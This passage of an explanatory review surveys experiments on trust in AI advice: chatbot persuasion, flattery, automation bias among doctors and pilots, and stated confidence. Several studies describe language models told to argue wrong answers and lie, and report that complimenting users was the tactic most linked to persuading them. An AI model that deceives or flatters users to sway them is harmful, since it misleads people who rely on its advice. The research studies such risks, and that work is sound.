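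A user who finds a chatbot's compliments excessive may therefore trust it less without becoming harder to influence. Sun and Wang's experiment cannot show whether this happened, because attitudes to driverless cars hardly changed with any of the chatbots. Participants were also giving opinions on a public issue rather than asking for a verdict on their own work.

Some participants nevertheless took the chatbot's agreement as a judgment of their reasoning. One 26-year-old man noticed that it agreed with him but did not think this was because of its programming. He wrote, "I think I was making good points about the future of driverless cars".

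## AI and human advisers arguing the same questions in conversation

Most of the experiments comparing machine and human advice gave the advice as a single number or written reply. In a conversation, an adviser can also answer objections, and over several questions the user may learn how often the adviser is right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how people respond to such an adviser.

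Participants first answered 30 questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, by choosing between two answers and rating their confidence from 0 to 100%. One question was whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone in a canoe drops a rock overboard (it falls). People got only about half right. They then discussed five of the questions, one at a time, with "an advisor", and could change their answer after each conversation. In the instructions, the researchers warned that the adviser might be wrong but did not mention that it was an AI. In the first three experiments, the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the researchers told to argue for an assigned answer and to lie if that helped.

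The adviser built a track record over the first four conversations by arguing for the right answer in all four, in two or in none. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer to a question the participant had been unsure about. The 123 students in the first experiment learned the correct answer after every conversation, while the 128 in the second never learned any of the correct answers. The table shows how many students switched to the adviser's answer on the fifth question.

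| Adviser's record on the first four questions | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Four right | 95% | 90% |
| Two right | 80% | 88% |
| None right | 61% | 89% |

Students who received feedback relied less on an adviser with a poor record. Without feedback, an adviser that had always been wrong was as persuasive as one that had always been right. Even with feedback, 61% of students accepted the fifth answer of an adviser they had just seen get four answers wrong. Some would have switched anyway because they were so unsure of their own answers, and the researchers put the rate expected by chance at about 40%.

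The third experiment was a harder test. The researchers randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. The last question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Instead of a conversation, some students saw only one line from an AI assistant presenting the wrong answer as correct. The table shows how many students gave up their correct answer.

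| Form of advice | Feedback | Adviser always right before | Adviser always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| One line | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| One line | No | 19% | 16% |

Feedback again decided whether the record mattered. The difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance.

### Why a bad record went unpunished

People who received no feedback noticed some of the adviser's errors. In the second experiment, when the adviser disagreed with them on one of the first four questions, they accepted its answer 83% of the time if it was always right and 53% of the time if it was always wrong. They had been very confident about these questions, which probably helped them resist false arguments. But this resistance did not carry over to the last question, where they were unsure. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt confident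 enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

The bicycle-shop owner may similarly see that a chatbot is wrong about her street and ignore it on that point, then accept what it tells her about insurance costs, which she knows less about.

Feedback changed people's opinion of the adviser more than it changed whether they followed its advice. In the first experiment, students rated the always-wrong adviser's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, yet most still followed its advice on the last question. They also could not tell which part of source credibility the adviser lacked, expertise or trustworthiness. They thought it about as likely that the adviser had made honest mistakes as that someone had instructed it to mislead them.

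### Trust that starts high

People relied heavily on the adviser from the start, although the researchers had expected them to be wary at first and to rely on it more as it proved itself. In the second experiment, the adviser persuaded about 89% of people on the last question without any feedback, nearly as many as the 95% it persuaded in the first experiment after four confirmed successes. Because reliance started so high, a good record could raise it only a little, but a bad record could lower it a lot. Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in AI advisers and lose it, rather than gaining it over time.

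The third experiment partly contradicts this. When people were confident in their own answer, an always-right adviser persuaded 38% of them without feedback and 67% with it. Feedback confirming the adviser's good record therefore seems to have considerably increased its influence on them. On questions they were unsure about, people may already have trusted the adviser so much that feedback could add little.

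The high starting level is also ambiguous, because people may have arrived with a high opinion of AI or may have found its arguments convincing regardless of the source. Someone with a new idea is usually in a position closer to that of the students who received no feedback. However, those students were discussing physics puzzles, with no money at stake and no pride in their answers. The adviser was also contradicting them, while a chatbot that praises a user's plan is usually telling them what they hope to hear.

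### An AI and another participant as advisers

In the fourth experiment, the researchers recruited 386 American adults online. Some people had an AI adviser, now GPT-5, and others had another participant as their adviser. Human and AI advisers had the same task of arguing for assigned answers, which were right on either all or half of the first four questions. Everyone received feedback.

Across all five questions, people ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the human advisers 65% of the time. These figures include conversations where the adviser defended the answer the person had already chosen. The table covers only conversations where the adviser disagreed.

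| Conversation | Agreed with the AI | Agreed with the human |
|---|---|---|
| First question, before any record | 83% | 50% |
| Last question, adviser always right before | 90% | 51% |
| Last question, adviser right half the time before | 55% | 45% |

Only the AI gained from having the better record. Among people whose adviser was right half the time, 74% agreed with the AI on the first question. On the last question, agreement was 90% after a perfect record and 55% after a mixed one. The rise from 74% to 90% was just statistically significant, and it was less certain when the researchers used a broader comparison. Starting instead from the AI's unrestricted first-question rate of 83% makes it look as if trust is mostly lost, but that rate is too high because the AI was arguing for the truth more often on the first question than on the last.

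A perfect record did not help the human advisers, possibly because people see machines as more consistent than humans and therefore treat a machine's past accuracy as a better guide to its next answer. The human advisers' poor explanations may also have made their record less convincing. Even when arguing for a correct answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the AI. One said that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity". Someone who hears a bad argument for a correct answer may reasonably conclude that the adviser was lucky.

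The one-line messages in the third experiment also became more influential when the assistant had a good record. This fits both accounts, because the messages came from a machine and contained no reasoning that could undermine it. The experiment did not include one-line messages from a human adviser, which would have helped to distinguish between the two accounts.

The researchers set how often each kind of adviser was right, so greater accuracy does not explain the AI's extra influence. Outside the experiment, giving the AI more weight might have been sensible, because the human advisers were ordinary participants who had found the questions as hard as everyone else, and an AI free to give its own answers would probably have known more than they did.

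### Presumed expertise or a better argument

People might have agreed with the AI more because they thought it was an expert. Nobody had told them whether their adviser was a human or an AI, but 94% of those talking to the AI recognised that it was an AI. People also agreed with the AI much more often than with a human on the first question, before either adviser had a track record.

The human advisers provide a partial test of this explanation, because 53% of the people talking to them thought they were talking to an AI. If that belief gave an adviser authority, these people should have been easier to persuade. But about half of people accepted the adviser's last answer whichever they believed (51% and 47%). The researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, and with only 123 people they could have missed a difference of 15 percentage points. Only nine people mistook the AI for a human,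 and they agreed with it at least as often as the others did.

The AI's messages were about four times as long as the human advisers' (a median of 237 characters against 56) and used mathematics in 59% of conversations, compared with 13% for the humans. The human advisers also failed to argue for their assigned answer in 9% of conversations, and in those they hardly ever persuaded anyone. Across all conditions, people gave up a correct answer 42% of the time after a conversation and 17% of the time after a one-line message from an AI assistant in the third experiment. A bare statement from a machine therefore had some influence, but the gap suggests that the AI's arguments mattered more than the AI label. The instructions had called the assistant "experimental", which may have made it seem less expert.

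*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of the message by limiting what the AI could write. Participants discussed British policy proposals with an AI or with elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their own earlier conversations. The AI still changed people's agreement with a proposal by 4.1 points more than the debaters did, on a 100-point scale. When the researchers limited its replies to human length and made it wait as long as a human would take to write them, its advantage disappeared (0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

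The restriction cut the AI's checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the groups of humans and AIs, those who made more such claims changed more minds, and false claims were about as closely linked to persuasion as true ones. After accounting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference between AI and human persuaders. The restricted AI also seemed more human, so the test changed more than the amount of information. Still, the results are consistent with an AI persuading largely by giving more reasons than a person has time to type.

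Speed probably mattered less in Jones and colleagues' experiment, where the AI's replies arrived about as slowly as the humans'. The length of the replies remains a likely cause. A chatbot that sends the bicycle-shop owner ten reasons to open her shop may influence her more than a friend who offers two, even if half of the chatbot's reasons are wrong and she considers it and her friend equally knowledgeable.

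When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable.

### Compliments from an adviser who disagrees

Jones and colleagues also looked for tactics associated with persuasion. They used an AI model to label the tactics in all 3,563 conversations from the four experiments, after checking its labels against human ones. When the AI adviser disagreed with the user, flattery was the tactic most strongly associated with persuading them. The odds that users would accept the AI's answer were about 2.5 times as high when its first message complimented their intelligence or reasoning.

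Unlike ordinary sycophancy, this flattery came while the AI was telling people they were wrong. A compliment may make it easier to give up an answer without feeling foolish. But the AI may also have complimented people who already seemed open to its view. This is less likely because the researchers accounted for whether a user's opening message disagreed or asked questions, but they did not assign flattery at random.

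Flattery also does not explain why the AI did better than the human advisers. On comparable questions, GPT-5 flattered people in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for the earlier GPT-4.5, but still persuaded far more people than the humans did.

### An expert label on the same message

In these conversations, the source and the message changed together. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) varied only the source in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. In 2024, they gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some people were told that "an expert AI model" trained in US policy wrote the message, others were told that a human policy expert wrote it, and the rest saw no author.

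The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale, and the labels made no detectable difference. Support rose by 1.04 points less under the AI label than under the human one (95% confidence interval from 2.89 less to 0.80 more). Compared with no label, the AI label added 0.11 points (−1.73 to 1.96). Inattention to the labels is unlikely to explain these results, since 92% of those who saw a label believed it. Among those who believed it, the gap between the AI and human experts was slightly larger, at 1.82 points, but could still be due to chance. Older people, however, responded less to messages labelled as an AI's than to those labelled as a human's.

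The comparison with unlabelled messages is more useful here because it shows how much calling the author an expert AI adds, which appears to be very little. In Logg and colleagues' first experiment, participants gave an estimate 50% more weight when told it came from an algorithm instead of other people. The same proportional increase here would have been nearly 5 points, well outside the confidence interval.

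The two results can both be right, because Logg and colleagues' participants saw a bare number and had little but the label to judge it by, while Gallegos and colleagues' participants could read the arguments. The second experiment also had no peer label. Crediting the message to another member of the public might have made it less persuasive, which would have given the AI an advantage over a peer but not over an anonymous author. Cheng and colleagues came closer to comparing AI with a peer, using replies about personal conflicts, and also found no label effect.

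Studies of conspiracy theories suggest that an AI can persuade people without being recognised as a machine. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that conversations with an AI weakened such beliefs even when people thought it was human. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, concluded that chatbots succeed despite being perceived as AI. According to the review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, the 554 participants in that study gave up more of their belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories when they thought they were talking to a person. The same review describes research in which an "AI-written" label made health corrections less persuasive, though strong arguments partly offset this.

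A chatbot's perceived trustworthiness may matter more than its perceived expertise. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people found a chatbot less persuasive when they were led to see it as politically biased, by 0.31 standard deviations with the stronger of two treatments. By contrast, Ibrahim and colleagues' warnings about sycophancy hardly reduced a chatbot's influence. Users may more readily believe that a chatbot is biased against their politics than that it is biased in their favour.

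### Seeming to know more than a peer

Few experiments directly test whether people think an AI knows more than a peer when both give the same advice. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) asked 285 American adults to rate advice to people facing financial decisions. Each piece of advice came in three styles with the same facts, figures, reasoning and recommendation. The AI version was neutral and analytical, the certified financial planner's was structured around principles, and the online forum's was informal and drew on personal experience. Some participants saw the correct source, some saw no source and some saw a false one.

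People thought the AI knew slightly more than a peer, the forum member (by 0.19 standard deviations), and less than the planner (by 0.20). Among people who saw no label, the gap between the AI and the forum member was 0.35, so the writing style was enough to produce a gap.

Although people thought the AI was more knowledgeable than the forum, the study reports no advantage for the AI in overall quality, trust in the advice or willingness to rely on it. People also found the AI version harder to read and more likely to mislead someone with little financial knowledge. The planner's version did better than both others on quality, trust and reliance.

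Correct labels had little effect on the ratings. Falsely labelling the AI version raised ratings of its quality and of how well it fitted the person's situation by 0.42 standard deviations each. The benefit was clearest when the AI version appeared under the planner's name. The researchers suggest this is because people examine advice more critically when it is labelled as AI and defer more when it is labelled as an expert's.

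These ratings are of advice given to someone else, so they don't measure what people do with advice they receive themselves. The researchers also wrote the AI version to sound neutral, while many chatbots are friendlier.

### Users who know the subject

In Jones and colleagues' study, general expertise did not detectably reduce how often the advisers changed participants' minds. Participants rated their own expertise in physics, logic and probability, and those who gave higher ratings answered more of the questions correctly but were persuaded just as often. Only 3% of the ratings were "advanced", so the study provides little evidence about real experts.

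In the first three experiments, people who enjoyed effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade. The adviser succeeded about 4 percentage points less often with people who scored one standard deviation higher on this trait. The researchers suggest that resisting a fluent and detailed argument takes a willingness to work through it.

In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) found signs that expertise makes a difference. They had 240 American investors rank three anonymised drug companies as long-term investments, discuss them with an AI and rank them again. The AI argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance. The table compares investors who called themselves advanced or expert with those who called themselves beginners or intermediate.

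| Response to the AI | Advanced or expert (88 people) | Beginner or intermediate (152 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Felt influenced (1 to 7) | 4.29 | 5.14 |
| Changed their ranking | 38.6% | 52.0% |
| Movement towards the AI's ranking (at most 4) | 0.96 | 1.40 |
| Rise in confidence (100-point scale) | 4.0 | 8.8 |

The more experienced investors felt less influenced and gained less confidence. They also moved less, but these differences were no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The analysis was also exploratory. It included many more people with real experience than Jones and colleagues' study did, which may be why expertise appeared to matter.

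Rahman and colleagues' study mainly tested personalised advice. When the AI connected its arguments to the investor's job, age, income and values, 59.2% of people changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% when it did not, although the recommendation and evidence were the same. People noticed that the personalised version had influenced them more, but they did not rate it as more correct, intelligent or trustworthy. This is further evidence that an AI can gain influence without seeming more expert. It may matter when people ask an AI to judge their own ideas, because someone who asks about a business plan usually supplies such details without being asked.

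Expertise protects people only if it helps them reject bad advice more often than good advice. The experienced investors moved less, but the stocks had no correct ranking, so their resistance was neither right nor wrong. In Logg and colleagues' study, national security professionals discounted an algorithm's advice and made less accurate forecasts as a result.

Jones and colleagues' data contain some evidence of this kind of protection, though it depended on knowing the answer to the particular question. Their statistical model predicts that an AI would persuade 82% of people who were 50% sure of a correct answer, but only 60% of those who were 90% sure. Confidence made less difference among people who began with a wrong answer (83% and 77%). Confident people were therefore better at resisting false arguments and almost as open to true ones.

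People cannot tell by introspection which kind of confidence they have. Participants were wrong in 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence.

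## Wrong AI suggestions in medical diagnosis

Experiments that give doctors wrong AI suggestions show how much expertise protects people from a machine's mistakes, because doctors have years of training in diagnosis and researchers can check their answers against a correct one. Most of this research concerns automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion instead of checking the evidence. This bias can cause errors of commission, such as reporting a tumour because the software wrongly marked one, and errors of omission, such as overlooking a tumour because the software marked nothing.

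The research began in aviation. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had 80 students follow a moving target in a flight simulator while watching a map and several gauges. Half also had a computer aid that announced when something needed a response. These students knew the aid could be wrong and the other instruments could not. According to Skitka's report *Automation*, the aid failed to announce six of 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. Overall, the aid still raised correct responses from about 84 to 89 out of 100.

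### Mammograms with planted errors

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms each on the BI-RADS scale, which classifies how suspicious a breast scan looks. Each scan had a suggested rating beside it, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product, though no such product existed. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating.

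| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists did about equally well when the AI's suggestions were correct, but even the most experienced were right less than half the time when the suggestions were wrong. Dratsch told RSNA in *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy* that their result was a surprise.

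These figures compare wrong suggestions with correct ones, not with unaided reading, so part of the drop comes from radiologists who would have rated a scan incorrectly without a correct suggestion. In a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed brain scans with and without AI markings. On scans where the AI had marked a harmless feature as a possible aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 23% unremarkable with the AI and 63% without it. Very experienced readers rated 63% unremarkable either way.

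Omission errors occur in radiology too. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites research in which faulty prompts from detection software made readers miss cancers they had identified without it. Machine errors also affect patients' treatment outside experiments. *Black Box Warning* describes a study of electrocardiograms that computers had misread as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drug treatment.

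### Doctors using language models that make mistakes

A language model usually gives reasons for its suggestions, and a doctor can often choose whether to ask for a suggestion. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from GPT-4o. The recommendations were error-free for half the physicians and contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases for the other half.

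| Average over all six cases | Error-free recommendations | Errors in three cases |
|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

If the errors did harm only in the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about twice the overall loss, or nearly 30 percentage points for the first-choice diagnosis. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. So training and the freedom to ignore ChatGPT were not enough to protect them. But because every physician in the trial had access to ChatGPT, the trial does not show whether faulty advice was worse than no advice.

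*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) compared doctors' diagnoses with and without AI suggestions. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation and suggested possible diagnoses, but the doctors saw them only in consultations chosen at random. Seeing the suggestions raised the share of consultations in which the doctor's list of up to three diagnoses included the right one from 62.3% to 74.6%.

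When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it made the same mistake 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who could not see it. This difference could be due to chance. Some cases mislead doctors and machines alike, so a person who shares a machine's error has not necessarily copied it. Similarly, a bicycle-shop owner who agrees with a chatbot's optimistic sales forecast might have been just as optimistic without it.

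Specialised training seems to help most when the error is obvious. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 trainee radiologists written descriptions of invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. Early-stage trainees recommended the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was sound and in 45.3% when it was wrong. For advanced trainees, who had all completed a breast imaging rotation, the figures were 90.7% and 89.3%.

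The wrong estimates differed from the sound ones by at least 33 percentage points, and the advanced trainees evidently noticed. Their median confidence in the wrong estimates was 1 on a five-point scale, compared with 3 among the early-stage trainees. With only ten people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small effect on the advanced trainees, but it suggests that people can discard a machine's bad advice when they know enough to recognise it.

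### The same X-ray advice from an AI or a radiologist

None of these experiments shows that doctors followed the advice because it came from a machine. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the advice's source mattered, with 138 radiologists and 127 physicians trained in internal or emergency medicine. Each participant diagnosed eight chest X-rays with written advice, which was correct for six and wrong for two. Human experts had produced all the advice, but some participants read that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

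Wrong advice reduced accuracy whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a human. Radiologists performed about 40% better with correct advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians about 38% better. The label had no detectable effect on accuracy in either group. The non-radiologists' diagnoses were slightly more accurate under the human label, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

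Accuracy varied much more from physician to physician than between the AI and human labels. About 28% of the radiologists were wrong both times they received wrong advice, and 28% were right both times. Among the other physicians, about 42% were wrong both times and 17% were right both times. The radiologists rated advice lower in quality when they thought it came from an AI, but this did not detectably change how they used it. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, a later experiment that used only correct advice, found however that physicians rated the AI's advice higher than a human's.

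People can evidently follow bad advice from a machine without thinking it more expert than a human specialist. But Gaube and colleagues did not show that perceived expertise is irrelevant, because the human adviser was an experienced radiologist and the physicians may have deferred to both advisers as experts. A better test would also attribute the same wrong advice to a medical student. If physicians followed the student just as often, the likely cause would be the advice itself, which can draw their attention to whatever on the X-ray seems to support it.

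### Time pressure and the effort of checking

People may also follow a machine because checking it takes time and effort. The students in the flight simulator believed that the gauges were always right and that the aid's instructions were right only about 82% of the time (the actual figure was 94%), so they could not have been following the aid out of a belief that it was more reliable than the gauges. But the tracking task needed nearly constant attention, and pressing the button indicated by the aid was easier than checking the gauges first.

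The students' opinion of the aid may still have mattered. Those who believed it made their responses more accurate, or that it took over responsibility for monitoring, made more errors of both kinds. However, they gave these opinions after the task, so some may have been explaining their own behaviour.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested the effect of time pressure. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. Half the images in each round had a time limit. The AI improved accuracy overall, but experts also gave up correct assessments for wrong ones after seeing its estimates, at a rate of about 7%.

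The time limit did not make these reversals more frequent, but it led the experts to rely more on the AI, and their errors were larger when they wrongly followed it. With or without a time limit, their own first estimates influenced their final answers slightly more than the AI's estimates did. More experienced experts relied on the AI less. Time pressure seems to increase reliance on a machine, but people also follow its errors when they have time, as the physicians in the Pakistani trial did with more than 12 minutes per case.

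The effect of checking effort is harder to isolate. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. *Automation bias*, an earlier paper by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, describes an experiment in which airline pilots who felt accountable for their performance were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. But the researchers' attempt to make pilots accountable did not significantly change the pilots' performance. Conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

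*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians could consult GPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases. The recommendations for three of the cases contained serious errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the judgments of three other models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the physicians who saw only the recommendations. The benchmark figure could have changed how expert ChatGPT seemed, while the traffic light showed physicians where to look for errors. Because the same group received both, the trial cannot show which helped.

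Perceived expertise and effort partly overlap as explanations, since people who think highly of a machine have less reason to check it. An experienced doctor may resist a wrong suggestion because she thinks less of the machine or because she can spot the error quickly.

### When reasons and citations make errors convincing

If the main problem were effort, a model could reduce it by showing its reasoning. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases without AI or with one of three kinds of answer from GPT-4. The table shows how much each kind of answer improved accuracy over having no AI, and how often the radiologists gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was wrong.

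| GPT-4's answer | Average length | Change in accuracy | Matched a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 63 words | +5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses | 209 words | +2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 189 words | +12.2 points | 30% |

Only the improvement with step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Radiologists matched GPT-4's wrong first choice far more often when they saw a ranked list than when they saw reasoning of about the same length, so length alone does not explain how often doctors follow bad advice. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, 28 physicians rarely improved their diagnoses when a model's list of suggestions lacked the right one, and seeing the model's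 reasoning afterwards did not help.

The evidence an AI cites can mislead doctors even when they examine it. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer questions about skin disease, first alone and then after seeing an answer from CORA, an AI assistant that cites medical sources. Before giving their final answer, the physicians had to judge whether each citation supported CORA's answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The table covers the 219 decisions in which only the physician or only CORA was right at first.

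| What the physician did | A citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted CORA's correct answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Kept their own correct answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When CORA was wrong but physicians judged its citations relevant, most of them gave up a correct answer. They had looked at the sources, so failure to check does not fully explain the change. However, these judgments were not randomly assigned, and physicians who already found CORA's answer convincing may have been more inclined to see its citations as support.

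The physicians did not rely on CORA too much overall. It was right in 171 of these 219 decisions, while the physicians ended up right in 141, so they would have done better by adopting all its answers. This calculation is possible because Chanda and colleagues chose questions with known answers. A person can make errors of automation bias and still give a machine too little weight overall.

### From a scan to a business plan

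Such a calculation isn't possible when the bicycle-shop owner asks a chatbot about her plan, because nobody yet knows whether the plan is good. Checking the answer is also harder for her than looking at a scan again, because she would have to survey customers, compare rents or run a trial stall. If people defer more when checking is harder, she may be more inclined than a radiologist to accept the answer. Time pressure is less likely to affect her, since she can usually take weeks to decide.

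Errors of omission may be the greater danger for her. If the chatbot lists three risks but leaves out that her lease forbids repair work, investigating those three carefully will not reveal the problem, and she may take the list's thoroughness as a sign that nothing else is wrong. A radiologist at least knows which parts of a scan to examine when the software marks nothing.

The doctors' training also makes them an imperfect comparison for a shop owner. A first-time owner reading a sales forecast is more like the early-stage trainees, while someone who has run several shops should find it easier to reject a bad forecast.

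Unlike the doctors, who had no reason to hope for one diagnosis over another, people also have a stake in how their own ideas are judged, which gives them more reason to resist criticism than praise. The medical experiments may therefore understate how readily people accept a machine's mistaken praise of their own ideas and overstate how readily they accept its mistaken criticism.

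## Answers with stated confidence, doubt or no answer at all

A chatbot could make its mistakes easier to resist by stating how sure it is of each answer, or by giving no answer when it doesn't know. This helps only if its stated confidence matches how often it is right and people rely on it more when that confidence is higher.

### Confidence as a sign of expertise

People who cannot check an answer can still notice how sure the speaker sounds. Suppose the bicycle-shop owner's friend is right nine times out of ten after saying "definitely" and six times out of ten after saying "I think so". The friend's tone helps her decide how much weight to give each answer. A chatbot that sounds equally sure whether it is right or wrong doesn't help her in this way, but she may still treat all its answers like the friend's "definitely". MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney argue that confidence is influential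 because people who have no other information assume that a confident source is likely to be correct.

Karmarkar and Tormala (2010) argued that experts are an exception. In three experiments, consumers read persuasive messages from sources who varied in expertise and in how certain they sounded. Non-experts were more persuasive when they expressed certainty, but experts were more persuasive when they expressed minor doubts (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2010). Tormala proposed that a mismatch between expertise and certainty makes a message more intriguing. The closer attention that follows should help a message with good arguments, as it did in Petty and colleagues' exam experiment.

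A larger experiment did not support this theory, which predicts that people who see a chatbot as an expert will find it more persuasive when it admits some doubt. Løhre, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty, expertise, and persuasion*, repeated the second of the three experiments, which used a restaurant recommendation, with 1,018 people. Expressing certainty made the recommendation more persuasive by 0.18 standard deviations overall (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.36). The effect was 0.28 for experts, although the theory predicts a negative effect for them, and 0.10 for non-experts, which could be due to chance. The better evidence therefore suggests that sounding sure makes any source slightly more persuasive, though neither experiment tested a machine.

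A chatbot that expresses doubt will probably lose a little influence, which is good when the doubt is justified. If the chatbot has little basis for judging whether a town can support another repair shop, its answer should carry less weight. The loss is harmful when the chatbot expresses doubt about answers that are usually right.

### A confident source who turns out to be wrong

Confidence can make people less credible once a mistake is discovered. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, Tenney and colleagues (2007) had people judge a confident and an unconfident witness to a car accident. According to the British Psychological Society, people at first found the confident witness more credible, but found the unconfident one more credible after learning that both had been wrong about what they had been doing earlier that day.

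Both witnesses had made an error, so accuracy alone does not explain the reversal. The researchers concluded that people judge a source's calibration, meaning how well its confidence matches its accuracy. A witness who was unsure about the mistaken detail had signalled that it might be wrong. In later experiments, MacCoun and colleagues had people choose between two opposing witnesses and again found that neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom they believed. Young children do not seem to judge sources this way. In *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, adults and children aged five and six all considered confidence and accuracy, but only the adults discredited poorly calibrated sources.

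If people judge chatbots as they judge witnesses, a chatbot that confidently gives the wrong address for a supplier will lose more trust than one that gives the same address but advises checking it. But people lose little trust in a source if they never learn of its errors, as in Jones and colleagues' experiments without feedback. A chatbot that was overconfident about sales forecasts could therefore keep the shop owner's trust for a long time if it was careful about addresses, which she can check at once.

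### What a model's explanation leaves out

When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each option, and the probability of the chosen option is a fairly good guide to whether the answer is right. Users normally see only the text, which may not convey how reliable the answer is. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of this information reaches users. They showed 122 people answers from three models, with the models' usual explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right.

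The table shows how well the models' internal probabilities and the readers' estimates distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Each score is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Model and type of question | Model's internal probability | Readers' estimate |
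|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Readers also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy, perhaps partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 got only 55% and 50% of the multiple-choice questions right, so readers who expected the models' usual performance would have overestimated them. This overestimation does not explain the gap in the table, because the scores depend only on how people ranked the answers.

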